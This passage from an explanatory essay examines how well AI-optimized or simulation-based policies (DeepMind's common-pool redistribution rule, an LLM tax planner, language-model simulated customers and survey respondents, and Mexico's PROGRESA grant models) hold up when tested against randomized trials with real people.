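The AI rule came from the same kind of loop, but it was optimized for the total number of coins players kept over 40 rounds rather than for votes. The researchers recorded 303 games under hand-written rules, trained a prototype, and recorded 234 more games under it. They trained virtual players on all 537 games, then trained the AI rule on those virtual players. Some exploratory games with people had already suggested that this rule was strong, so the first experiment, with new groups, also tested that impression.

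In that experiment, 160 groups of four played, with 40 groups under each rule. Players under the AI rule kept about 150% more coins than those under the proportional rule, the best of the baselines. Their earnings were also more equal, with a Gini index of just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4. The proportional rule permanently stopped making offers to at least one player in every group. The AI rule also stopped making offers to players who kept too much, but typically for one to five rounds, and then drew them back with a generous offer.

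### 271 rounds in simulation and 40 in the trial

The results of the human games fell almost entirely within the range that the virtual players had produced for total earnings, inequality, the number of active players and the round in which the pool ran out. Koster and colleagues compared the distributions by overlaying their plots, which is less exacting than a formal test of fit. The match is still impressive, because the virtual players had never seen games under the final AI rule. It's also a little surprising, because the researchers had picked the four virtual players partly for producing high earnings under the hand-written rules and low earnings under a random one, which does not directly reward accuracy.

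Koster and colleagues conclude that the model could in theory predict the success of any new rule. The evidence covers only a handful of rules in the first 40 rounds of one game.

The preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) describes 512 simulated games per rule, each of which could run for up to 1,000 rounds, whereas people played 40 rounds. In the simulations, the pool lasted an average of 271 rounds under the AI rule (standard deviation 251), 105 under the proportional rule and 32 under the equal rule.

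Over those 40 rounds, the AI rule did not reliably sustain the pool longer than the proportional rule. The pool survived to the end in 65% of games under the AI rule and 60% under the proportional one. The simulated advantage of 271 rounds over 105 must therefore come almost entirely from rounds that no human group played. If 35% of the simulated games also ended within 40 rounds, the others would have to last about 400 rounds on average for the mean to reach 271. Human groups might last that long, or they might get bored, or one player might eventually take everything. The virtual players were trained on 40-round games, so their training data doesn't include what people do in round 300.

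A later experiment tested whether the AI rule worked only because players were new to it. Eighty groups played three games in a row, half under a retrained version of the AI rule and half under the proportional rule. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the AI rule. They fell under the proportional rule, even though those players had read an explanation that the pool would last if everyone kept 29% of each offer. This is good evidence that experience does not undo the AI rule's advantage. The experiment shows little about how long the pool can last, because the pool was refilled to 200 at the start of each game and the games averaged only 27.5 rounds.

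### A rule that people could understand

The AI rule was a network with a memory, which made it hard to explain. Koster and colleagues studied its offers and noticed that it shared more equally when the pool was full. When they fed it a pool size that was 90% too low, its offers became about as unequal as the proportional rule's.

They turned this into a simple rule by letting w in the formula depend on the pool: w = (R/200)^k. They tried about a hundred values of k on the virtual players, and k = 22 produced the highest earnings. With a full pool, this rule makes equal offers. But w falls to 0.32 at 190 coins and 0.10 at 180, so the rule is close to proportional unless the pool is almost full. This policy was also optimized in simulation, though people chose its form and the computer tuned only k.

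In the second experiment, with 40 groups per rule, players earned more under the simple rule and the AI rule than under the proportional rule. Earnings did not differ reliably between the simple and AI rules, but the simple rule produced more equal outcomes. Simulations with the virtual players had predicted this pattern without using data from any games under the simple rule, making this one of the better out-of-sample forecasts in this literature.

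The researchers then retrained everything on 990 games and tested the new AI rule against the simple one, with 80 groups each. The new rule produced higher earnings (z = 2.35), as it was optimized to do, but also more inequality. Players rated the simple rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again.

However, differences in what players were told confound the ratings. Players under the simple rule had read a description of how it worked, while players under the AI rule had read only that it aimed for everyone to earn as much as possible. The explanation may account for part of the simple rule's popularity. In practice, the effects of a policy and its explanation are hard to separate, because a government can explain how a policy works only if an explanation is available.

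It is also unclear how much the retraining helped. The first AI rule tied with the simple rule and the second beat it, but the second comparison had twice as many groups. With 40 groups per rule, the second AI rule's lead would have given a z of about 1.7, which is not significant by the usual standard, so the first AI rule may have had a similar lead that the smaller experiment did not detect. The third experiment did not compare the two AI rules directly.

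### What another round of trials can fix

Repeated trials are a good remedy for one specific fault, the optimizer's tendency to settle where the agent model is too favourable, because each trial collects data on human behaviour at exactly that point. In the straight-line example from Bastani and colleagues, one trial at the chosen setting would reveal the error, and a refitted model could avoid it. The next search may settle on a rule that relies on a different error, so the process can be trusted only when a new search returns a rule close to ones people have already played and a final trial with new players confirms it.

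This kind of loop is practical because a game takes half an hour and costs a few pounds per player. For a tax or a benefit, each round could take years.

The loop cannot correct assumptions that every trial shares. Members of the same team write in their review *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) that data from such simulations are only as valid as the model is plausible and well fitted. More trials improve the fit, but they don't make the model more plausible if they all use the same four-person game.

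Like the AI Economist's human test, that game puts everyone under the rule and includes the financing, but it leaves out most of the surrounding economy, including prices and wages. Players receive their coins as a gift, so a rule cannot discourage anyone from earning them. A rich player can stop contributing but cannot move away, hide income or lobby for a different rule. One person's decision visibly changes what the others get in a group of four but not in a country of millions, so the retaliation and goodwill that virtual players have learned to imitate may be much weaker in a country.

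The players also learned the investment game's rules by playing ten rounds under them, with no description of the rules and without knowing whether a person or a computer was in charge. Koster and colleagues note that people sometimes behave differently when they read about a rule than when they experience it, and might prefer a human referee simply because the referee is human. When a real policy is introduced, people are told about it, know who made it and hear arguments about who benefits.

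Cheap experiments, such as games with forty players instead of four or with coins that people have to earn, could narrow some of these gaps. So far the team has changed the common-pool game's basic settings only in simulation. With a larger pool or faster growth, the AI rule produced higher earnings and less inequality, although it had trained on a single value of each. Those results depend on virtual players trained on data from people who had played with only one pool size and one growth rate.

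## Language-model respondents compared with real trials

DeepMind's virtual players learned from thousands of recorded games, so they could imitate people only in games that people had already played. A language model learns from a huge amount of text and can play a customer or a taxpayer in situations where nobody has collected data. A researcher describes a person and a choice, and the model returns an answer. If those answers matched what people do, a government could try thousands of policies on simulated respondents, then run a much smaller trial, or none.

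### A tax schedule with no human test

Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, rebuilt the AI Economist's tax problem with language models in place of its neural networks. Up to 100 workers, all played by the small model Llama-3.1-8B, each have a persona (such as a nurse or a start-up founder) and a skill level drawn from US Census data. They choose how many hours to work each week and earn their skill multiplied by their hours. Another language model acts as the planner. Each tax year, it reads a summary of incomes, utilities and the best tax rates so far, then shifts each bracket's rate by up to 20 percentage points. The workers share the tax revenue equally. The planner tries to maximize the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by that worker's pre-tax income so that low earners count for more.

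In the paper's main comparison, which used seven tax brackets, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93% over US federal rates, while a Saez schedule raised it by 114%. The researchers found this Saez schedule by searching around the planner's solution, and they argue that the formula needs such a starting point. The abstract, however, claims that the planner achieves higher welfare than Saez's formula. That claim may refer to another Saez schedule described in the paper, which was computed once at the start.

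Karten and colleagues report no test with people. They scored the Saez and federal schedules on language-model workers too. The Census data make the starting incomes realistic but do not show how people's hours change when a tax changes, which the agent model has to get right.

The 93% also depends on these workers' unusual utility function, which includes a penalty when a worker answers "no" to whether the tax system is satisfactory. The researchers had language models set the penalty so that a rate one bracket out of line halves a worker's yearly utility. Changing a "no" to a "yes" can therefore roughly double a worker's utility without changing anyone's income, and much of the gain over federal rates could come from such changes.

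### Simulated customers and 67 real tests

Online retailers constantly run A/B tests, which randomly assign each visitor to one of two versions of a page, so they have plenty of trials to check a simulator against. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) compared a simulator at Amazon with 67 past tests of marketing material, using the click-through rate (the share of visitors who click) as the outcome.

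They call their method a simulated randomized controlled trial. For each test, they built 1,000 agents, each based on the profile of a real customer who had taken part. They showed every agent both versions, in random order, and asked whether the customer would click. The difference in click rates is the simulated effect, and its error has two parts:

simulated effect − true effect = (effect if every customer were simulated − true effect) + (simulated effect − effect if every customer were simulated)

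The first bracket is the agent error, which comes from the language model and from whatever the profiles leave out, such as a customer's mood. The second is the subsampling error, which comes from simulating only some of the customers. Suppose a banner actually raises clicks by 1%, a simulation of every customer would show 6%, and a simulation of 1,000 customers shows 5%. The agent error is then +5 percentage points and the subsampling error is −1. Adding agents shrinks only the subsampling error, so larger simulations of this banner would converge on 6% instead of the true 1%.

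The simulator predicted the correct direction in 70% of the tests (about 47 of 67), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The 70% figure slightly understates its accuracy, because about a third of the real tests were inconclusive and their measured direction is partly noise.

Reproducing the decisions from real trials is a harder test. Hut and Masoero sorted each result into "launch", "harmful" or "inconclusive" according to the probability that the effect was positive. The simulated and real decisions agreed 41% of the time, against 33% by chance, a difference that is hard to distinguish from guessing given the standard error of six points. The simulator typically produced effects several times too large, which made its predictions far too confident. Hut and Masoero conclude that the simulator is not yet useful for launch decisions without calibration.

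To calibrate the simulation, the researchers first simulated customers' clicks in the period before each test, when everyone saw the old version. They fitted a curve that converted simulated clicks into actual ones, then applied the same curve to the test. In 16 of the tests, this cut the squared prediction error by a factor of about 77, and so the typical error by a factor of about nine.

The improvement may be less impressive than it sounds because most of the true effects were small, so predicting zero every time would also have removed most of the error. Hut and Masoero do not report that comparison. A curve fitted to a period with no treatment can correct how often simulated customers click, but that period provides no data on how people respond to a new banner. The economists who predicted the effect of Mexico's school grants from untreated families used an economic model to infer how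 families would respond to the grants.

Sorting candidates by predicted direction could still save money. If half of 100 banners would raise clicks and the simulator is right 70% of the time for both good and bad banners, sorting keeps 35 of the good ones and 15 of the bad ones. The share of tested banners that raise clicks then increases from 50% to 70%, but 15 good banners are never tested. Hut and Masoero warn that the discarded ideas may be those that help customers the simulator represents badly.

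### Correcting synthetic choices with a tenth of a trial

A small trial is a better basis for correcting simulated responses, because it shows how people respond to the treatment itself. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed a three-stage method in *Agentic Economic Modeling*. A language model produces synthetic choices, a second model learns from a small human sample how to correct them, and ordinary statistical methods then estimate the effect from the corrected choices.

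Their main test used a field experiment in which an online retailer added new features to its fast delivery options in some parts of the United States. The retailer assigned the features by three-digit postal area, with 906 areas in total. The experiment measured the share of orders sent by same-day delivery, which the features lowered by 0.6 percentage points over about two months.

The researchers then acted as if they had data from only a small part of this trial. They divided the areas into four groups by whether they had received the new features and whether they had same-day delivery. They drew 10% of each group at random, about 90 areas in all, and kept the remaining 90% for checking.

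The language model played residents of each area and chose delivery options for real past orders. Uncorrected, it put the effect at −350 basis points, almost six times too large. When the researchers told it the usual local delivery shares in the prompt, the estimate became +4, which has the wrong sign. Their correction instead gives each combination of persona and order a weight and adjusts the weights until the weighted choices match the real shares in the sampled areas. With 95% confidence intervals, the results were:

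| Source of the estimate | Effect on same-day share (basis points) |
|---|---|
| People in the sampled 10% of areas | −57 ± 27 |
| Weighted synthetic choices, other 90% | −65 ± 10 |
| Alternative correction, other 90% | −39 ± 9 |
| People in the other 90% | −60 ± 9 |
| People in all areas | −60 ± 8 |

The weighted estimate is close to the truth, but so is the estimate from the small human sample alone, which missed by three points while the model missed by five. Adding the language model narrows the interval from ±27 to ±10. Achieving that with people alone would take about seven times as many areas, so the saving would be large if the interval could be trusted.

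The alternative correction, a neural network trained on the same 10% of areas to predict each human choice directly, is a reason for doubt. Its interval, −48 to −30, is just as narrow but excludes the measured effect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals do not account for the correction model having the wrong form. A retailer that had run only a tenth of the trial would have two narrow, conflicting intervals, both compatible with its estimate of −57 ± 27 from the human data.

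Correcting the synthetic choices worked less well with data from a shorter trial than with data from a smaller one. The effect among people was −17 basis points on the first day, −37 over the first week and −60 over the whole experiment. The corrected estimate was −41 using the first week's data and −24 using the first day's, the latter reported in the conference version, *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2026). The synthetic customers therefore did little to close the duration gap between the early effects and the full effect. The conference version gives the first-day estimate a very narrow interval, from −26 to −22, which is far from −60. The preprint gives no interval for this estimate, because researchers cannot draw alternative first days at random as they can draw alternative regions.

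A safer method is prediction-powered inference, which Zhang and colleagues describe and partly leave for future work. It takes the average prediction for a large population and adds the average difference between actual and predicted outcomes in a random human sample. If the predictor is fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average however bad the predictions are, because the human sample measures their bias. Bad predictions still make the estimate less precise. If the predictions correlate at ρ with people's outcomes and the researchers scale them optimally, n people give about as precise an estimate as n/(1 − ρ²) people would without predictions. A sample of 100 is then equivalent to about 133 people at a correlation of 0.5 and 526 at 0.9.

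High correlations for individuals are hard to achieve. In a separate survey about choosing between shops, the language model picked the same option as the customer 42.8% of the time with no personal information. Adding a demographic profile, including age and education, did not help (42.4%), but adding seven of the customer's earlier choices instead raised the figure to 52.4%. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* also describes replacing human subjects with simulated ones as unreliable, and mainly studies other uses of the predictions.

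### Forecasting trials whose results the model cannot have read

The best-known evidence for language-model respondents comes from the 2024 paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, had GPT-4 answer as members of such samples, and compared its answers across the experimental conditions. Over 476 effects, the predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real results, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. In another early test, on one large experiment about emotions and social perception, Woike found correlations of 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

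A correlation doesn't show whether predicted effects are the right size, and it would still be perfect if every one were six times too large. These experiments also mostly measured what people said in a survey a few minutes after reading something, whereas a benefit trial measures months of work or school attendance.

The model may also be recalling published results from its training data. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues note in the journal version of *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026) that GPT-4's training data ended before many of the studies in their archive came out. Vivalt applied a stricter rule in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026). She used only trials whose results first became public in 2026, after the cutoff date of the model she was testing, and excluded any disclosed earlier in a talk,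 abstract or news story. The models had no internet access and had to report any result they recalled. Recall is a real risk, because they reported some results for trials she had excluded, though none for the trials she kept.

Vivalt gave each model a trial's published plan and asked it to predict the effect, rather than having it simulate respondents. Her main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was tested on 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a benchmark that predicts the average effect from the other papers. As a further check for leaks, she removed up to half of the papers, starting with the best-predicted ones, and the forecasts still beat that benchmark.

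Astra's mean squared error is 0.0145 after Vivalt removes the noise in the trials' own results. By the sample-size formula, that makes the forecast about as accurate as a trial with 140 people per arm, or 220 if each question, rather than each paper, gets equal weight. This is remarkable for a forecast that takes minutes and costs almost nothing, but detecting an effect like rule B's would require a trial with 6,400 people per arm.

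### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Simulated respondents have done worse than these direct forecasts at estimating the size of effects. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three language models answer as each of the 59,508 participants in an experiment that tested 11 messages about climate change in 62 countries. The models' answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, only slightly worse than the 23 to 24 points for regressions trained on human data. But the models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions.

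A simulator's error in estimating a treatment effect can be larger or smaller than its error in predicting each group's answers, because the effect is the difference between the groups. If the simulator puts both groups 20 points too high, the errors cancel and the effect is correct. If it puts one group 3 points too low and the other 3 points too high, each prediction is close but the effect is off by 6 points.

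Li and Ji then chose a prompt as a careful analyst without trial data would, by trying several on the control group and looking for the one that produced the most realistic answers. That prompt, which gave the model real answers from similar people, made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the estimated effect on environmental action rose from 8 points to 44. A prompt based on a psychological theory made the estimates more accurate in eight of nine combinations, but selecting for realistic control-group answers would not have consistently picked it.

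Errors were largest for action. Belief in climate change correlated with action at only 0.11 among the human participants, compared with 0.39 among the simulated ones and 0.75 under the theory-based prompt. The models seem to predict people's actions from their beliefs, which is a serious fault in an agent model for taxes or benefits.

All three models were small and old by 2026, and newer ones may do better. Training on human data may also help. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a model on responses from 210 experiments. In studies it had not seen, its answers were 26% closer to the human distribution than the original model's. But Li and Ji found that closer answers are a poor guide to accurate effects, so the trained model's estimates of effects need to be checked separately.

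A model may also correctly predict the direction of an effect when asked, yet fail to reproduce the effect when it plays the participants. *Bias Cascade* (2026) introduces a set of 30 classic experiments for testing simulated effects, with direct questions about each effect's direction. It also gives a formal argument that matching people's isolated actions does not guarantee the right collective effect. A direct forecaster like Vivalt's avoids this problem, but it produces only a number for each policy and no simulated economy to inspect.

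### Why good forecasts may not survive an optimizer

There is a reasonable case for optimizing with a forecaster as good as Vivalt's. Suppose that policies with a forecast gain of 0.3 have a true gain of 0.3 on average, and that the same holds at every other level. If the candidates are independent draws from the population on which the forecaster was validated, the one with the highest forecast will, on average, achieve its forecast gain. The optimizer's curse disappears because the forecasts are already adjusted for error. Vivalt finds that average results rise roughly in line with the forecasts, and that for five of six models, the 80% intervals contained the result about 80% of the time.

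However, an optimizer considers a different range of policies from those tested in trials. Researchers run trials of treatments that they expect to help, and Vivalt's sample contains relatively few harmful effects. A program searching over tax rates also considers schedules that no sensible person would propose. *Building an Atlas of Social Experiments* (2026) predicts a new treatment's effect from similar past experiments and states the assumption this requires, which is that effects do not change abruptly between similar treatments. There may be no past experiments similar to an extreme tax schedule.

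Forecasts can have a small average error and still lead an optimizer to choose a useless rule, as in the straight-line example from Bastani and colleagues. Random checks can miss the problem too. In an invented example, a forecaster predicts the gains from 1,000 rules. The forecasts are exactly right for 990 of them, whose gains range from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. The other ten rules do nothing, but the forecaster predicts a gain of 0.5 for each. The average error is 0.005, less than a tenth of Astra's median error, yet the optimizer is certain to pick one of these ten. Researchers who checked 36 rules at random would miss all ten about 70% of the time, and they would miss them more often if they checked only rules that looked plausible.

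Vivalt reports that errors in real forecasts are also concentrated, with a few papers accounting for much of the average squared error. Wide intervals tend to accompany large errors, so an optimizer could avoid rules with uncertain forecasts. But nobody has shown that the intervals remain reliable for rules unlike any already tried.

Agentic Economic Modeling fitted its correction to data from areas that had received the new delivery features, then used it to predict the effect of the same features in other areas. This is evidence that the correction works in new places, but an optimizer needs a correction that also works for new policies, which this does not test.

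### What happens when everyone is treated

None of these studies separately measured market-wide effects. In the A/B tests, both groups of customers shopped at the same store at the same time. The delivery experiment treated whole postal areas, so its result may include local side effects, such as busier delivery routes. But the retailer treated 449 of the 906 areas and did not vary the share of customers treated within each area, so the data cannot separate those effects from customers' direct responses. Vivalt's forecasts are predictions of each trial's reported results, so they omit any effects the trial left out.

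The LLM Economist puts everyone under the same tax and returns the revenue to them, but it fixes each worker's hourly pay, so wages would stay the same even if half the population stopped working. Adding a labour market to the simulation would be easy, but checking its predicted wages would require trials that varied the share of people treated.

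## Mexico's school grants and the schedule a model preferred

In 1997 the Mexican government began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural mothers if their children attended school, and ran a randomized trial of it in 506 villages. The economists Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin built a structural model without data on families who had received grants, then compared its forecast with the trial's results. Another team of economists, Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago, used the trial's data to build their model. Both teams simulated other grant schedules and concluded that Mexico should move money from younger pupils to older ones. Mexico later tried such a schedule in its cities.

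### The grants and the trial

Mothers in the poorest households received a payment for each child in grades 3 to 9 who attended at least 85% of classes. The grants rose with the grade because older children can earn more by leaving school. In secondary school they were higher for girls, who had traditionally enrolled less. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, list these monthly amounts for late 1998, when ten pesos were worth about a dollar:

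| Grade | Girls (pesos) | Boys (pesos) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 105 | 105 |
| 6 | 135 | 135 |
| 7 | 210 | 200 |
| 8 | 235 | 210 |
| 9 | 255 | 225 |

With smaller payments for food, the average family received about $55 a month, or a quarter of its income.

The government could not start everywhere at once, so it chose at random which villages in the trial would go first. Payments began in 1998 in 320 villages and almost two years later in the other 186. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, report the effect on boys from eligible families in October 1998:

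| Age | Enrolment in late-starting villages | Effect of the programme (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | +0.5 |
| 11 | 93% | +2.9 |
| 12 | 83% | +6.1 |
| 13 | 78% | +4.8 |
| 14 | 58% | +14.2 |
| 15 | 46% | +6.2 |
| 16 | 29% | +3.0 |

The average effect was 5 points, slightly larger for girls. The peak at age 14 is uncertain, with a standard error of about 4 points, and it falls to 8.4 points when the economists allow for differences in enrolment before the programme began. The overall pattern is clearer. Nearly all ten-year-olds were already in school, so the grants for early grades mostly paid families to send children to school who would have gone anyway.

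### How wages can stand in for a grant

Schooling was free up to grade 9 and nobody had yet received a grant, so there were no data on how families respond to the price of school. Todd and Wolpin instead used the wages a family gives up when a child studies rather than works.

They explain the idea with a family that has one child and makes one decision. The parents earn y, the child could earn w, and the family values a year of school at α + ε pesos. Here α is the average value across families, and ε is a family's own deviation from it, with standard deviation σ. School is worth y + α + ε to the family and work is worth y + w, so the child goes to school if ε is greater than w − α. If F is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of children at school is

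1 − F((w − α)/σ).

Researchers can estimate α and σ by comparing attendance among families whose children could earn different wages. A grant of b pesos lowers the cost of school from w to w − b, so attendance rises by

F((w − α)/σ) − F((w − b − α)/σ).

A family whose child could earn 300 pesos by working or get 200 for attending school behaves like a family whose child could earn 100 pesos, with no grant. If 60% of children attend when the wage is 300 and 80% attend when it is 100 (invented figures), a grant of 200 should raise attendance in the first group from 60% to 80%.

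This works only if the families facing low wages are otherwise like those facing high ones. The wage a child could earn is also hard to know, because only about 8% of children aged 12 to 15 worked for pay. Todd and Wolpin therefore needed something that affects wages but not how much parents value school, and they used the distance from the village to the nearest city. But parents near a city might value school more because city jobs reward it, and the model's estimate of their response to wages would then be wrong.

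The method also assumes that a peso of grant and a peso of lost wages affect the decision equally, an assumption Attanasio and colleagues later tested.

### A forecast from families without grants

The full model covers whole families over many years. Todd and Wolpin proceeded as follows:

1. **Choose the families.** They used landless households with a wife under 50. There were 1,362 in the late-starting villages, observed in 1997 and 1998, and 1,949 in the early-starting villages, observed only in 1997, before payments began.
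2. **Describe their choices.** Each year, a couple decides whether to have another child and whether each child aged 6 to 15 goes to school, stays at home or, from age 12, works for pay. Parents value consumption, children and their children's schooling. They cannot save or borrow.
3. **Solve the model.** A computer works backwards from the year the wife turns 59 to find the couple's best choice in each situation. A couple with three children aged 12 to 15 can have 54 options in a single year, so the researchers used approximations.
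4. **Fit the parameters.** They adjusted the parameters to make the observed choices as likely as possible. The model has three types of family, which differ in traits such as how much they value school.
5. **Add the grants.** They put PROGRESA's payments into the family budget and solved the model again.
6. **Compare.** They checked the predicted attendance against the treated villages in the 1998–99 school year.

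Wise made this kind of check in 1985 with rent subsidies, but according to Todd and Wolpin's later survey, economists did not readily adopt it until decades afterwards. The check matters because researchers often revise a model until it fits their data. Todd and Wolpin chose the form of their utility function partly in this way, so a good fit to the same families would have been weak evidence for the model.

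Their test was not fully blind, however. Todd had already co-written an evaluation of the trial's effect on enrolment, so the team knew roughly what the model should predict. Nothing suggests that they tuned it to match, but a forecast published before the trial would have been stronger evidence. A revised version appeared as Wolpin and Todd's *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006).

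### Close on attendance, less close on effects

The 2003 version gives three estimates of the measured effect. One compares treated and untreated villages in 1998, another compares the treated villages before and after the grants began, and the last subtracts the difference between the two groups in 1997 from the difference in 1998. It also gives three predictions, one for each group of families observed without grants. The table shows the range of each, in percentage points:

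| Group | Attendance with grants, actual | Attendance with grants, predicted | Measured effect | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls 12–15 | 74.4% | 74.9% | 7.9 to 11.5 | 6.4 to 10.1 |
| Boys 12–15 | 76.3% | 77.1% | 3.1 to 6.8 | 7.7 to 10.8 |
| Girls 12–15, behind in school | 71.4% | 72.3% | 12.7 to 14.5 | 8.2 to 10.7 |
| Boys 12–15, behind in school | 71.6% | 72.9% | 4.0 to 7.4 | 10.6 to 11.8 |
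| Girls 13–15, behind, finished primary | 51.5% | 58.7% | 7.1 to 21.2 | 16.2 to 25.9 |
| Boys 13–15, behind, finished primary | 58.3% | 66.7% | 0.8 to 5.7 | 13.7 to 19.0 |

The model predicted 97.1% attendance for both girls and boys aged 6 to 11, and actual attendance was 98.5% for girls and 98.7% for boys. Splitting the older children by age shows larger errors. Among those aged 14 and 15, the prediction was 6 points too low for girls and more than 4 points too high for boys.

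The model predicted boys' attendance under the programme accurately because two errors offset each other. It overestimated the effect of the grants and underestimated attendance without them. It implies that only about 65% of the boys in treated villages would have attended in 1998 without grants, whereas 72.5% attended in the villages that had none. As with the simulated answers about climate change that Li and Ji studied, an accurate prediction of the level did not guarantee an accurate prediction of the effect.

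Chance could explain why the model's prediction for boys missed the measured effect. The 1998 comparison between villages includes only 262 treated boys and 182 untreated ones, so the simple standard error of the measured effect is about 4 points, and more if boys in the same village behave alike. The 95% interval runs from roughly −4 to +12, which includes everything the model predicted for boys aged 12 to 15. In the full trial, which also covers families with land, boys benefited about as much as girls. But the model's success with girls is equally uncertain. Their measured effect was 7.9 points, give or take about 9, so predictions of 2 or 15 points would also have fallen within the interval.

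Anticipation of the grants could bias the trial itself. If families in the late-starting villages had expected grants soon, some might have kept their children in school to qualify, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. Todd and Wolpin relied on administrators' assurances that the surveys had not revealed the plan, and found that the model fitted 1998 about as well as 1997. Attanasio and colleagues also found no sign of anticipation, but noted that families who knew about the grants and could not borrow against them would have shown none either.

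### The schedule with more money for older pupils

Todd and Wolpin then simulated about ten other policies over a family's whole life. These are some of the results:

| Policy | Girls' schooling (years) | Boys' schooling (years) | Cost per family (pesos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grants | 6.29 | 6.42 | 0 |
| Actual schedule | 6.83 | 6.96 | 26,096 |
| Grants for grades 6 to 9 only | 6.67 | 6.79 | 15,691 |
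| Grades 6 to 9 only, 43% larger | 6.97 | 7.07 | 25,193 |
| 30,000 pesos for finishing grade 9 | 6.50 | 6.58 | 36,996 |
| 5,000 pesos a year, no conditions | 6.41 | 6.53 | 237,000 |

Ending the grants for grades 3 to 5 would save 40% of the cost, but in the simulation it also removed about 30% of the gain in schooling, even though almost all young children attend school anyway. A younger child's grant adds to the family's income, which makes it easier to keep an older sibling in school. Families with one child therefore lost nothing from the cut, while those with five or more children lost about 35% of their gain.

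In the model, spending the savings on 43% larger grants for grades 6 to 9 made the total gain about a quarter larger for girls and a fifth larger for boys than under the actual schedule, at slightly lower cost. Families whose children left school before grade 6 would get nothing from the new school grants.

This schedule is a small-scale example of a policy optimized in simulation. The optimizer's curse should be milder here than in a long automated search because there were so few candidates. But the predicted advantage is also small, at 0.14 years for girls and 0.11 for boys, and the paper gives no margin of error for it.

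The trial validated predictions only for the actual schedule. No village offered a grant of 300 pesos for a girl in grade 7, as the new schedule would. Every treated village also offered grants for younger siblings, so the trial did not compare families with and without them. It therefore did not test the sibling effect, which determines how much harm cutting those grants would do.

The new schedule also depends on the part of the model that fitted worst. The forecast was much too high for boys who had finished primary school but were behind, and larger secondary grants are supposed to keep these pupils in school. The model also predicts that only 20% of girls and 23% of boys would finish grade 9 without grants, but before the programme, about 31% of both sexes aged 16 to 20 in eligible families had done so. If more pupils reach the later grades without grants than the model predicts, larger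 grants for those grades would cost more than predicted, and more of the money would go to families who did not need the incentive.

### Is a peso of grant worth a peso of wages?

Attanasio and colleagues fitted a simpler model to boys aged 10 to 16 in both groups of villages. Because some of these boys had received grants, the researchers could estimate the effects of grants and wages separately. Children of different ages in the same grade were entitled to the same grant but could earn different wages, which also helped separate the two.

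A school grant and a child's wage could affect schooling differently if money is worth more to a family when the child is at school than when the child works. Suppose that a peso is worth 1 when the child studies and θ when the child works. If Y is the parents' income, g the grant, w the child's wage and a the burden of child labour, then school is worth Y + g and work is worth θ(Y + w) − a. An extra peso of grant adds 1 to the value of school, while an extra peso of wages adds θ to the value of work. A researcher who has only wage data and wrongly assumes that θ is 1 will misjudge the grant's effect. Who receives the money may also matter, because PROGRESA paid mothers, while a child's wage might go to the child or the father.

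The grant counted about four times as much as the wage, with a standard error of about 1.4, and a statistical test clearly rejected the hypothesis that the two count equally. Taken literally, a ratio of four means that money is worth only a quarter as much to a family whose child works, which is hard to believe. The estimated wage effect may be too small. It is correct only if children's wages differ between villages because of demand for labour and not because of families' preferences, an assumption that Attanasio and colleagues call central. The grants also came with health visits and courses for mothers, which might themselves have encouraged schooling. Any of these explanations would make wages an unreliable substitute for grants.

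The researchers also fitted their model to the late-starting villages alone, using wages as Todd and Wolpin had done. That version predicted an average effect of 3.1 points for boys, compared with 5.0 in the trial. The version fitted to both groups gave 4.7, but this closer match is less impressive than it seems because the researchers had already used the trial's results to fit it.

Attanasio and colleagues suggest that Todd and Wolpin's model may have done badly for boys because it treated grants and wages as equivalent, but the error is in the wrong direction for that explanation. If grants are more powerful than wages, a forecast based on wages should be too low. It was too low in Attanasio and colleagues' own test, but Todd and Wolpin's forecast for boys was too high. The two models covered different families and ages, but they relied on the same kind of wage variation in the same villages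 and still erred in opposite directions, which suggests that other modelling choices mattered at least as much.

### Child wages in treated villages

PROGRESA assigned whole villages to treatment or control. Most of the villages were isolated, and more than half of their households were eligible, so Attanasio and colleagues could measure a general-equilibrium effect, the rise in child wages when fewer children work. Boys' wages were about 6% higher in treated villages, with a 95% interval from just under 1% to about 12%.

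Higher wages draw some children back to work. When Todd and Wolpin simulated a 25% rise in child wages alongside the grants, the gain in schooling fell by 15% for girls and 31% for boys. If the loss is proportional to the rise, a 6% wage increase would remove only about 4% of girls' gain and 7% of boys'. The market effect seems real but small here, though it might be larger under a schedule that takes more teenagers out of work.

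Attanasio and colleagues note that educated villagers mostly get higher wages from their schooling by moving to cities. If a national programme sends many more of them there, that gain might shrink, and a comparison between villages would not reveal the change.

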